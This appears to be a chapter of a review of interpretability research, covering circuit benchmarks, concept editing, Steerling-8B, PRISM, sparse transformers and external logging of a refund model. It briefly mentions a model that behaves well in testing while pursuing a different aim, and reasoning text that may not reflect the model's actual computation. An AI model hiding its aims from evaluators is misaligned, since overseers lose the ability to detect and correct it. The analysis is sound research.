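Researchers used to test each new method on their own choice of task and score, which made methods hard to compare. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a common set of tests. It uses four language models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama-3.1 8B, and tasks such as choosing the right name, arithmetic and school science questions. Every prompt comes with fixed altered versions for patching, so all methods are compared using the same inputs.

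One track of the benchmark tests methods for finding circuits. It replaces everything outside the proposed circuit with activations from an altered prompt and computes

$$f = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{nothing})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{nothing})}$$

Here *m* is the logit difference between the right answer and the altered prompt's answer, and "nothing" means that the experimenter has replaced every component. If the full model scores 4, the empty circuit −4 and the proposed circuit 2, then *f* is 6/8, or 0.75, which is 0.25 short of a perfect match. One of the benchmark's two scores averages this distance over circuits of many sizes, so 0 is best. (The other rewards circuits that perform the task well.)

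The best method overall refines attribution patching by averaging gradients at several points between the altered input and the original, instead of using the gradient at one point. Its distance ranged from 0.01 to 0.04 on the name task and was 0.22 on the hardest science questions, compared with about 0.7 for random circuits.

A small distance shows that a circuit reproduces the model's preference for one answer over another, but not that the model uses that circuit. Mueller and colleagues therefore trained a model to do the name task with a circuit they had specified, and scored each method by how often it ranked a connection from that circuit above one from outside it. Guessing would score 0.5, and the overall winner scored 0.71. A cruder version of attribution patching, which uses average activations as replacements, scored 0.78, although its distance on the name task in GPT-2 was about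 ten times the winner's. Patching each connection exactly scored only 0.28, possibly because the long running time limited the number of examples. These results come from a single small model, but they suggest that the methods best at reproducing behaviour are not always best at finding the true circuit.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition based on the benchmark. The best entries combined several scoring methods or filtered out connections whose effect changed sign between samples of the data. The gains in distance were small, often about 0.01, partly because the easier tasks left little room for improvement. On multiple-choice questions with Llama, the filtering method scored 0.45, much worse than the best existing method's 0.09.

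*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the circuit with the better faithfulness score is actually the better circuit. It compares pairs of circuits of equal size by how often each agrees with the full model's answers on new prompts. For circuits from four common search methods, the one with the better score agreed less often in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs. A better search cannot fix this, because selecting circuits by this score would still reject some of the better ones it found.

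They attribute many of these errors to the test conditions. Replacing everything outside a circuit also changes the inputs to the components inside it, so a circuit can score well because it happens to work with the replacements. When they restored some of the original signals in 100 selected cases, the ranking reversed in 96. The error rate also depends on the kind of replacement. On a task about comparing years, using activations from other prompts gave the wrong ranking in 4.4% of pairs of artificially edited circuits, while using zeros did so in 53.4%, which is about chance.

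Some of the disagreement is unavoidable, as Geng and colleagues acknowledge, because the faithfulness score compares whole probability distributions while the check counts matching answers. Their check also runs each circuit with the signals around it replaced, so it doesn't measure the mechanism directly either.

The benchmark's other track concerns concepts. Researchers propose an algorithm with an intermediate value, such as the carry in addition, and a method has to find where the model stores it. The score is interchange intervention accuracy, as described earlier. These are averages over layers for Llama-3.1 8B:

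| Concept | DAS | Plain dimensions | Sparse autoencoder features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter of the correct option | 88% | 85% | 74% |
| Position of the correct option | 74% | 69% | 55% |
| Carry in addition | 54% | 47% | 38% |

DAS has an advantage because it learns its directions from the proposed algorithm. The other two methods use the algorithm only to choose among existing units, so comparing them with each other is fairer. In that comparison, the autoencoder features did no better than the plain dimensions of the activation vector, even though the features are meant to separate concepts.

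Arad and colleagues report that methods with non-linear maps made significant gains on this track in the later competition. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved that an unrestricted map can make any algorithm fit, so a higher score from a more flexible map may reflect the map more than the model.

### Using an explanation to correct a model

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether access to a model's internal state helps correct its mistakes. They gave Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct 400 patient cases, of which 144 involved a hazard such as a drug interaction or a suicide risk. The model flagged 65 of these, or 45%. Yet a probe trained on its activations ranked a random hazardous case above a random harmless one 98.2% of the time. Basu and colleagues describe this as a gap of 53 percentage points between what the model knows and what it does.

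The real gap is probably much smaller. The two percentages measure different things, so subtracting one from the other has no clear meaning. The 45% also depends on a keyword search that missed some valid warnings, and a refined search raised it to 73%. The probe's task may also have been easier than it looks. A physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases for the study, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones came from real patient messages. A probe that recognised only which set a case came from would score about 83%.

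The attempts at correction are more informative. Basu and colleagues tried three kinds of edit on Qwen and one on Steerling-8B, the Guide Labs model with built-in concepts. These are the best results with each method's main settings:

| Edit | Missed hazards corrected | Correct warnings lost |
|---|---|---|
| Changing hazard concepts (Steerling-8B) | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Raising sparse autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
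| Patching along the direction from misses to hits | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Adding a similar direction found with probes | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

In Steerling, the best setting turned the hazard concepts off, which should have worsened the results. Turning off random concepts corrected even more cases (26) but lost 29 correct warnings. The changes therefore seem to come from disturbing the model and to be unrelated to what the concepts mean.

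The autoencoder features had no effect at all, but this is only weak evidence against autoencoders in general. Basu and colleagues trained theirs on only 400 cases, and an average of 1,455 features were active per token, compared with 235 in the transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku. With so many active at once, the features may not have separated the concepts well.

The last edit in the table helped, but it left 76% of the missed hazards uncorrected. Edits that swap one capital for another work far more often, which makes sense because the experimenter knows the desired answer and can search for an edit that produces it. Correcting a model in use, however, requires one edit that improves its decisions on cases whose answers nobody has checked. Basu and colleagues suggest instead using the probe to flag cases for a person to review.

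### Outputs of many tokens

Nearly all these figures concern a single output token. An answer of 500 tokens takes 500 forward passes. A graph for the last token covers the computation at all the earlier positions, but it treats the words the model has already written as if the user had typed them. Finding out why the model wrote one of those words requires another graph, which may lead back to an even earlier word. Each step back also involves one of the sampler's random draws.

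Testing whole sentences is more practical. When a model reasons at length before answering, an experimenter can remove one sentence of the reasoning, let the model write a different one, and have it continue to the end many times. If 90 of 100 continuations reach the original answer with the sentence in place and 60 of 100 do so with a replacement, the sentence raised the chance of that answer by about 30 percentage points. Testing 50 sentences this way takes at least 5,000 continuations. A small effect is hard to interpret, because the model may work out the same point again later, much as later layers can compensate for a disabled one.

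Written reasoning can also make it harder to trace how a network reaches its answer. In *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on artificial tasks, either to answer directly or to write out intermediate steps first (a chain of thought). When the tasks were comparing and sorting values, causal tracing showed that the important activations in the direct models were concentrated in the first seven layers. In the models that wrote out steps, it showed no clear link between particular tokens and the answer, possibly because the answer can be worked out from several places in the text, so no single activation is essential.

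The pattern was clear again on a task where each step depends on the previous result, such as finding the country where a person's employer is headquartered. Causal tracing can therefore still be informative when a model writes out its steps.

Pengmei and colleagues found that partway through training, models often gave correct answers after writing incorrect reasoning steps, and that the steps and answers became consistent only with further training. They caution against treating these written steps as an explanation of how the model reached its answer.

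### Complete mechanisms or useful tools?

Researchers disagree about how to respond to these difficulties. Barez and colleagues distinguish "ambitious" interpretability, which aims for a complete account of a model's mechanisms, from "pragmatic" interpretability, which aims for useful interventions, judged on practical test tasks. Google DeepMind's interpretability team argued for the pragmatic approach in late 2025.

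One argument for working on practical tasks is that they give faster feedback. A team that tries to explain a whole model may work for years without knowing whether its features are the right ones, whereas a team with a practical task can quickly test whether its method beats a simpler alternative. The results above lend this some support. Sparse autoencoder features did no better than plain dimensions on the benchmark, and in the hospital-style test a simple probe looked more promising for detecting problems than any of the edits did for fixing them. Partial tools can also be useful before anyone has solved the problems of coverage and attention.

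The case for complete mechanisms is strongest for failures that nobody has seen yet. A practical task needs examples with known answers, and there may be none for a model that behaves well in testing while pursuing a different aim. Barez and colleagues warn that safety guarantees based on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly. If half of the influence on an answer does not pass through the named features, that half could include the part that matters for safety.

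For tracing meaning, the pragmatic approach provides better tests but not necessarily better explanations. A probe that reliably flags a missed drug interaction would be valuable in a clinic even if no one learned why the model failed to mention the interaction. Swapping "Texas" for "California" is also a practical test, but it tests a claim about how the model reaches its answer. Progress on the bottleneck depends on tasks like this swap, which a method can pass only if its account of the model's steps is right.

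## Can a language model be built so that its concepts are traceable?

Researchers found the "Texas" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku only after training, and then had to test whether the model used them. Developers can instead choose the concepts first and train a model to make its predictions through them. Guide Labs did this with Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model. Madsen and colleagues present Steerling-8B as evidence that a model can be readable without being much weaker.

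Steerling's design extends the concept bottleneck model, which Koh and colleagues introduced for classification in 2020. Such a model might identify a bird by first estimating its wing colour and beak shape, then predicting the species from those estimates alone. People can inspect and correct the estimates. No fixed list of named concepts covers everything in ordinary text, so Steerling also has unnamed concepts and a residual for whatever the concepts leave out.

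### Five conditions

Madsen and colleagues call a model inherently interpretable if its training procedure ensures five things:

1. Nativeness: the variables that receive credit take part in computing the output.
2. Agreement: the attribution predicts, within a stated tolerance, how an intervention will change the logit.
3. Validity: training has prepared the model for the interventions in question.
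4. Interpretation: the description of each variable accurately tells people what it encodes.
5. Coverage: the variables account for at least a stated share of the prediction, and the model reports the rest.

Nativeness, agreement and validity concern causes, while interpretation and coverage concern meaning. No matter how well the transcoder features behind the Dallas graph predict the effects of edits, they fail on nativeness because Haiku itself never computes them.

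The definition does not set the tolerance or the required share, so whether a model qualifies depends on the values one picks. It also applies only to particular kinds of attribution. Madsen and colleagues do not claim that people can understand every neuron or attention head in Steerling.

### Building the list of concepts

Madsen and colleagues found no suitable list of concepts, so they derived one from text. They split 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages, and a language model tagged each passage with words for its subject, purpose and tone, producing about 14 million different tags. A program grouped tags with similar meanings, such as "missing pet" and "missing dog", and discarded the incoherent groups. A language model then named the remaining groups and merged near-duplicates, leaving more than 33,000 concepts. They trained a smaller model to assign these concepts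 and used it to label the 11 billion passages in the training data.

Most of the concepts are subjects, 38% of them in science, and only about 80 of the 33,732 labels concern tone. Each label applies to a whole passage and does not show which word expresses the concept. During training, Steerling therefore estimates the probability that concept *c* appears at least once among the passage's hidden tokens:

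$$P(c) = 1 - \prod_{t} (1 - k_{c,t})$$

Here $k_{c,t}$ is the activation of the concept at token *t*, a number between 0 and 1. If three tokens have activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, the estimate for the passage is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64.

Training on labels like these teaches the model what a passage is about, which is different from teaching it to represent the steps of its reasoning. The Dallas sentence would probably get a label for American geography whether the model worked out the state first or had memorised the answer.

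### Learning what a missing word looks like

Steerling is trained by masked diffusion. Training replaces a random share of the tokens with a mask token, and the model learns to restore the originals. To generate text, it starts with a block of 64 masks and fills in one position at a time, always choosing the one where its confidence is highest. Each position can attend to every position in its own block and in earlier blocks, but not to later blocks.

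Training on masked text gives a model a baseline that ordinary next-token models lack. To measure what "Dallas" contributes, one can replace it with a mask and run the model again, and the new input will resemble those the model was trained on. The masked word is hidden rather than absent, though, so the model may still predict that it is a city. The comparison therefore measures the effect of having "Dallas" there instead of an unknown word that would fit.

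In practice, Madsen and colleagues estimate this effect with integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients at *S* points on a straight line between two inputs. For an input token with embedding $T_i$, the score is

$$\frac{1}{S} \sum_{s=1}^{S} (T_i - T_{\text{mask}})^{\top}\, \nabla_{T^{(s)}}\, \ell_y$$

where $T^{(s)}$ is the *s*-th point between the mask's embedding and the token's. Madsen and colleagues describe this path as one of states that the model was trained on. But training only included the two ends. A point halfway between "Dallas" and the mask is a blend that corresponds to no token, so the gradients there have the same weakness as other unfamiliar inputs. Simply masking the word and rerunning the model would avoid the problem.

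### The concept module

The concept module sits between the last transformer layer and the unembedding matrix. It splits the transformer's final vector *h* into three parts:

$$h = \sum_i k_i K_i + \sum_j u_j U_j + \varepsilon$$

Each named concept has an activation $k_i$ and a learned direction $K_i$. The roughly 101,000 unnamed concepts have activations $u_j$ and directions $U_j$. The residual ε is whatever remains. In the final version, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts are active at a time.

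The unembedding step is linear, so every logit splits in the same way. Suppose that the logit of "Austin" gets 2.1 from a concept for Texas, 0.7 from a concept for capital cities, −0.3 from an unnamed concept and 0.5 from the residual:

$$2.1 + 0.7 - 0.3 + 0.5 = 3.0$$

Removing the Texas concept at this point lowers the logit to exactly 0.9, and removing the unnamed concept raises it to 3.3. All the other tokens' logits split as well, so one can calculate the new probabilities without rerunning the model.

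This exactness is easy to achieve because Steerling computes the residual by subtracting the concepts from *h*, so the parts always add up to *h*. With the residual in place, the split does not change the model's prediction. One could split the final vector of any language model this way, using any list of directions. The figure of 0.9 also depends on holding the residual fixed. If the program recomputed the residual after removing the Texas concept, the residual's contribution would rise from 0.5 to 2.6 and the logit would still be 3.0.

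Unlike an ordinary model, Steerling is trained so that its parts have specific roles. One penalty trains the named concepts to match the labels, another trains the unnamed concepts to represent what the named ones miss, and a third discourages the two groups from encoding the same information. Training also randomly drops out parts of the residual to keep the model from relying on it too much.

### Where the exact account begins

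The account is exact only from the concept module onward. It does not show how the transformer came to activate the Texas concept. All the attention and MLP layers come before the module, and they may have derived Texas from "Dallas", from a sentence much earlier in the prompt, or from a memorised phrase. An intermediate step may also be missing from the list. If the middle layers used Texas to find "Austin" and the final vector contained only the answer, the list could include a concept for Austin but none for Texas.

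Madsen and colleagues can change Steerling's output by adding a concept's direction inside the transformer, from a chosen layer onward. The exact split does not cover such edits, because the later layers respond to them. On a checkpoint from the end of the main training run, about a third of the less common concepts never became active at any strength. They attribute this to training never having included such edits, which makes it a failure of their own validity condition.

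They then added training with these edits. A language model judged the results on a scale from 0 to 2, for how strongly the text expressed the target concept and for how well it read:

| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt, before the extra training | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Adding the direction, before the extra training | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
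| Adding the direction, after the extra training | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Editing the model expressed the concepts more strongly than asking for them did, but the text was worse. Overall, the edits only drew level with a prompt, even after training designed to improve them. (The later checkpoint also had other additional training, so not all the improvement need come from the edits.)

### How much do the named concepts carry?

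The measure of coverage compares the sizes of the three contributions to a logit:

$$\frac{|\text{named}| + |\text{unnamed}|}{|\text{named}| + |\text{unnamed}| + |\text{residual}|}$$

Steerling's average score was 0.876 after its second stage of training and 0.893 after instruction tuning. The score counts unnamed concepts in full, so it is only an upper limit on the share that comes from named concepts. In the example above, the named concepts contribute 2.8, the unnamed one 0.3 in size and the residual 0.5, which gives 3.1/3.6 = 0.86. If the named concepts contributed 0.3 and the unnamed one 2.8, the score would be the same, but a reader would learn very little about the answer's meaning.

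Removing the residual would raise the score to 1 by definition. Madsen and colleagues tried this and found that it weakened the model too much, so the residual evidently still carries important information.

### Do the names fit?

A language model named the concepts, and it could have given plausible names to meaningless groups, so Madsen and colleagues had nine annotators review 100 concepts, typically with three annotators per concept. For each concept, the annotators saw only a list of words that were unusually common in passages with that label. They judged that the words formed a recognisable concept in 55% of responses and were incoherent or noisy in 17%.

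Eight annotators then rated possible names for 34 of the concepts without knowing where the names came from. On a scale from 1 to 5, the library's names averaged 3.98 and names written by other people averaged 3.50. Names of similar but different concepts scored 2.72 or less.

These results support the claim that the library's names describe the labelled text. They do not test what Steerling's variables encode, because the word lists came from the labels, not the model's activations. To test the variables, Madsen and colleagues took the tokens that each concept's direction promotes most and asked a language model to rate how well they matched the concept's name. The average rating was 3.77 out of 5, and 3.81 after instruction tuning.

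A direction can promote the right words and still carry extra information, a problem called concept leakage. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a variable labelled "sports" that also encodes gender. Removing it would change the logit by exactly the predicted amount, but a reader would wrongly conclude that only sport had influenced the answer. Training naturally leads to leakage because it rewards better predictions, and small differences in an activation can encode information that improves them. For instance, the model could learn to give "sports" an activation of 0.80 in texts about women and 0.85 in texts about men.

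To limit leakage, training at first replaces the model's concept activations with the correct labels, which contain no hidden information. It gradually stops doing so, because labels are not available when people use the model. After that, only the penalty for mismatched labels keeps the activations matched to their concepts. Madsen and colleagues track four interpretability measures, but none tests directly for leakage. One of them, the overlap between the named and unnamed concepts, rose from 1.55 to 2.86 during instruction tuning. A direct test could take passages that are equally about sport and check whether the "sports" activation predicts gender. It could then vary the activation within the range seen in those passages and check whether this affects the model's use of words such as "he" and "she".

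### What does it cost?

To measure how much the concept module raises the loss, Madsen and colleagues trained smaller next-token models and masked diffusion models, each with and without the module. At each of several compute budgets, they looked for the model size with the lowest loss, then fitted a curve to how that loss falls as the budget grows. The loss fell slightly faster with the module than without it. They conclude that the module raises the loss by a small amount that stays fixed as scale increases.

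The evidence does not fully support this conclusion. The module made up about 89% of all parameters in the smallest models, compared with 4% in Steerling. This put the smallest models at a large disadvantage that shrank as the models grew, which would make the loss fall faster whatever happens at larger sizes. The compute budgets for the models with concepts also differ by a factor of only 31, although Madsen and colleagues describe the range as three orders of magnitude. Steerling used about 250 times as much compute as the largest of these models.

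The fitted curve predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling, fairly close to the actual 2.72 for such a large extrapolation. But the curve covers only models with the module. Nobody trained the same 8-billion-parameter model without it, so the module's effect on loss at that size remains unmeasured.

Comparisons with other open models are less direct, because those models had different data and between 2 and 16 times as much compute. These are average scores on two different sets of benchmarks, one for the basic models and one for versions trained to follow instructions:

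| Model | Basic | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | not included |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Steerling's basic version scores about 11% below the average of the others, which matches the claim that it is within roughly 10% of its peers. The instruction-tuned version, which is closer to what people would use, scores 26% below. LLaDA, the most similar in design, is also a masked diffusion model of the same size, and it scores well above Steerling in both versions. Some of these gaps must come from compute and data, and the table can't show how much comes from the concepts.

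Madsen and colleagues also report that all four interpretability measures improve as models grow. One of these, the concept loss, measures how well the model detects the labelled concepts, and Steerling scores 0.002, where 0 is perfect. But the score is an average over 33,732 concepts, nearly all of them absent from any given passage. If a passage has about eight labels, as in their tests of the labelling model, a model that gave every concept the same tiny probability would score about 0.0023. Steerling's low score is therefore weak evidence that it finds the right concepts.

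One fitted curve predicted that the overlap between Steerling's named and unnamed concepts would be 2.16. Another curve, which treated model size and data separately and fitted the small models more closely, predicted 0.62. Lower overlap is better, so the actual value of 1.55 was better than the first curve predicted but worse than the second predicted.

All this evidence comes from the developer, and no independent group appears to have checked the coverage, the scaling results or the amount of leakage. In the independent study of patient cases described earlier, Basu and colleagues tested whether Steerling's concepts could be used to correct decisions. The poor results count against that use, but the study did not test the attributions themselves.

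### Similar texts and influential texts

Steerling can also list training passages related to its output. The system averages the model's internal vectors over part of the output and searches the 11 billion passages for the closest matches. Madsen and colleagues state that this measures similarity, not influence. For "Austin", it would return passages about Texas and its capital, even if the model would have given the same answer without training on them.

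Madsen and colleagues say that such a search is meaningful if it uses the same internal representation as the prediction. But their index contains vectors from a separate embedding model, and a small network translates Steerling's vectors into that model's format, so the similarity is not entirely Steerling's own. The network learns to reproduce the vector that the embedding model would produce for the same text. If it did this perfectly, the search results would depend only on what Steerling wrote, not on how it generated the text.

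Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Language Models*, tie predictions to training data more closely. Two members of the team also worked on Steerling, so this is a related design from the same company and not an independent one. Their architecture, PRISM, has a bank of learned vectors called prototypes. At each position it compares the transformer's final vector *z* with every prototype and keeps the few most similar. The logits are then

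$$\ell = W r + \sum_i a_i\, (W p_i)$$

where $p_i$ is a prototype, $a_i$ is its similarity to *z* (never negative), *r* is the residual and *W* is the unembedding matrix. Two extra training penalties keep the prototypes close to real text. One pulls each prototype towards the most similar token vector in the current batch, and the other pulls each token vector towards its nearest prototype.

In one example, the model has to finish a sentence about a boy called Timmy, who learns that a little of something can mend what is broken. Its candidate words include "help", "glue", "love" and "patience". PRISM can show which prototypes supported each word and which training passages lie near those prototypes. The prototypes have examples from the start, but a language model names them only after training, based on the words they promote and the texts around them. Steerling's concepts, by contrast,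 already have meanings when training starts.

The prototypes are also meant to reduce the computation needed to estimate influence. The influence formula given earlier needs the inverse of the curvature matrix *H*, which in a dense model links every parameter to every other. Ley and colleagues argue that sparse prototypes make the matrix closer to a set of separate blocks. For 1,000 prototypes with 1,000 numbers each, the full matrix would have a trillion entries, while 1,000 separate blocks would have a billion in total. They report attribution about 500 times faster than existing methods with the same memory. This speedup does not show that the estimates are accurate, and an estimate confined to the prototypes leaves out whatever a training text changed in the transformer below them.

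Ley and colleagues trained models with 130 million to 1.6 billion parameters on up to 50 billion tokens. On average, these matched or beat dense models of the same kind, or scored within 2.5 percentage points of them. This is a better test of whether the design lowers performance than Steerling's benchmarks, because the comparison models were built to match, but the models tested are much smaller than Steerling. Like Steerling, PRISM is limited because its residual restores the original vector and the transformer that produces that vector remains unexplained.

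### Making the whole network sparse

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make the layers themselves readable in *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (2025). They forced most of a transformer's weights to be zero during training, so that each neuron had only a few connections. They did not supply any concepts, but hoped that this sparsity would force the network to keep its steps separate.

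To find the circuit for a task, the researchers removed as much of the model as possible while it could still do the task. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with a similar loss. One task was to close a Python string with the matching quotation mark. One neuron in an early layer detected quotation marks, and another distinguished single from double. An attention head then found the opening mark and copied its type to the end of the string. This is a nearly complete account of a computation from input to output, which neither Steerling nor PRISM provides.

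The sparse models needed roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. The tasks were also simple, with clear rules. Matching quotation marks, for example, is much simpler than finding the capital of the state that contains Dallas, which is one of the simplest questions people have traced in a large model.

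### Checkpoints along the way

Yang argues that a single layer of concepts is not enough, because it shows only one moment in a computation of many steps. Yang proposes building models with several symbolic checkpoints between input and output. Each checkpoint is a variable whose meaning people can read without any outside tool, and later steps depend on it, so changing it changes the result. Neural networks, whose internal workings could stay opaque, would compute the values of these variables.

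For the Dallas question, such a model might have slots for the city, the state and the capital. One network would fill in "Dallas", a second would use that to fill in "Texas", and a third would produce "Austin". If the third network received only the name of the state, changing "Texas" to "California" would have to give "Sacramento" (if the network knew the capital). Researchers wouldn't need to search for features or argue about which direction means Texas. But Yang's definition requires only that later steps depend on the checkpoint, not that all the information they use passes through it. If the third network also received the word "Dallas", it could combine the two, and the trace would again be incomplete.

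Yang gives two reasons for needing several checkpoints. The first is a test by Basu and colleagues, which Yang takes as showing that a single concept layer can't trace a bad output to its cause. However, that test was about correcting answers, and a trace can be right even when editing what it finds doesn't correct the answer. The second is Poggio's theorem that any efficiently computable function can be built from a network of simple parts. The theorem shows that a suitable breakdown exists, but not that the parts would be meaningful to people or that training would find them.

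No general system of this kind exists, and Yang reports no experiments. The closest example is NLProlog, which answers questions through a chain of logical proof steps and uses a neural network to judge whether two terms are similar enough to match. People can read the steps but not the similarity judgements. Yang lists three obstacles to a more general system. There is no universal system of symbols, nobody has found a general way to connect symbolic and neural parts, and it is unclear which kinds of knowledge belong in which part. Some knowledge is a matter of degree, such as whether two words are near-synonyms, and some is all-or-nothing, such as whether a line of program code follows the grammar.

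### Records and rules outside the model

A company that uses a language model to handle refunds can already log every step around the model, including the customer's message, the model's reply, the proposed refund and the result of each check. Ordinary code can then enforce rules, such as refusing any refund larger than the order and sending anything above $100 to a member of staff. These checks always give the same result for the same input, and they can stop a payment before it happens.

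Suppose the model proposes a refund of $80 for an order of $90. The log shows that the proposal passed the rules, but not why the model chose $80. The entry would be the same whether the model calculated the price of a damaged item or copied a number that the customer demanded. Asking the model for its reasons only adds text to the log, and that text may not describe the computation either. Yang similarly argues that a check on finished written reasoning can reject the text but can't identify the computation that produced it.

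Logs and rules are still the most dependable of these options for controlling what a system does, because they work with any model and don't require anyone to interpret its activations. Logs can also make a later trace possible if they hold everything an exact replay needs, because an investigator can then repeat the run that produced the $80 and intervene on it.
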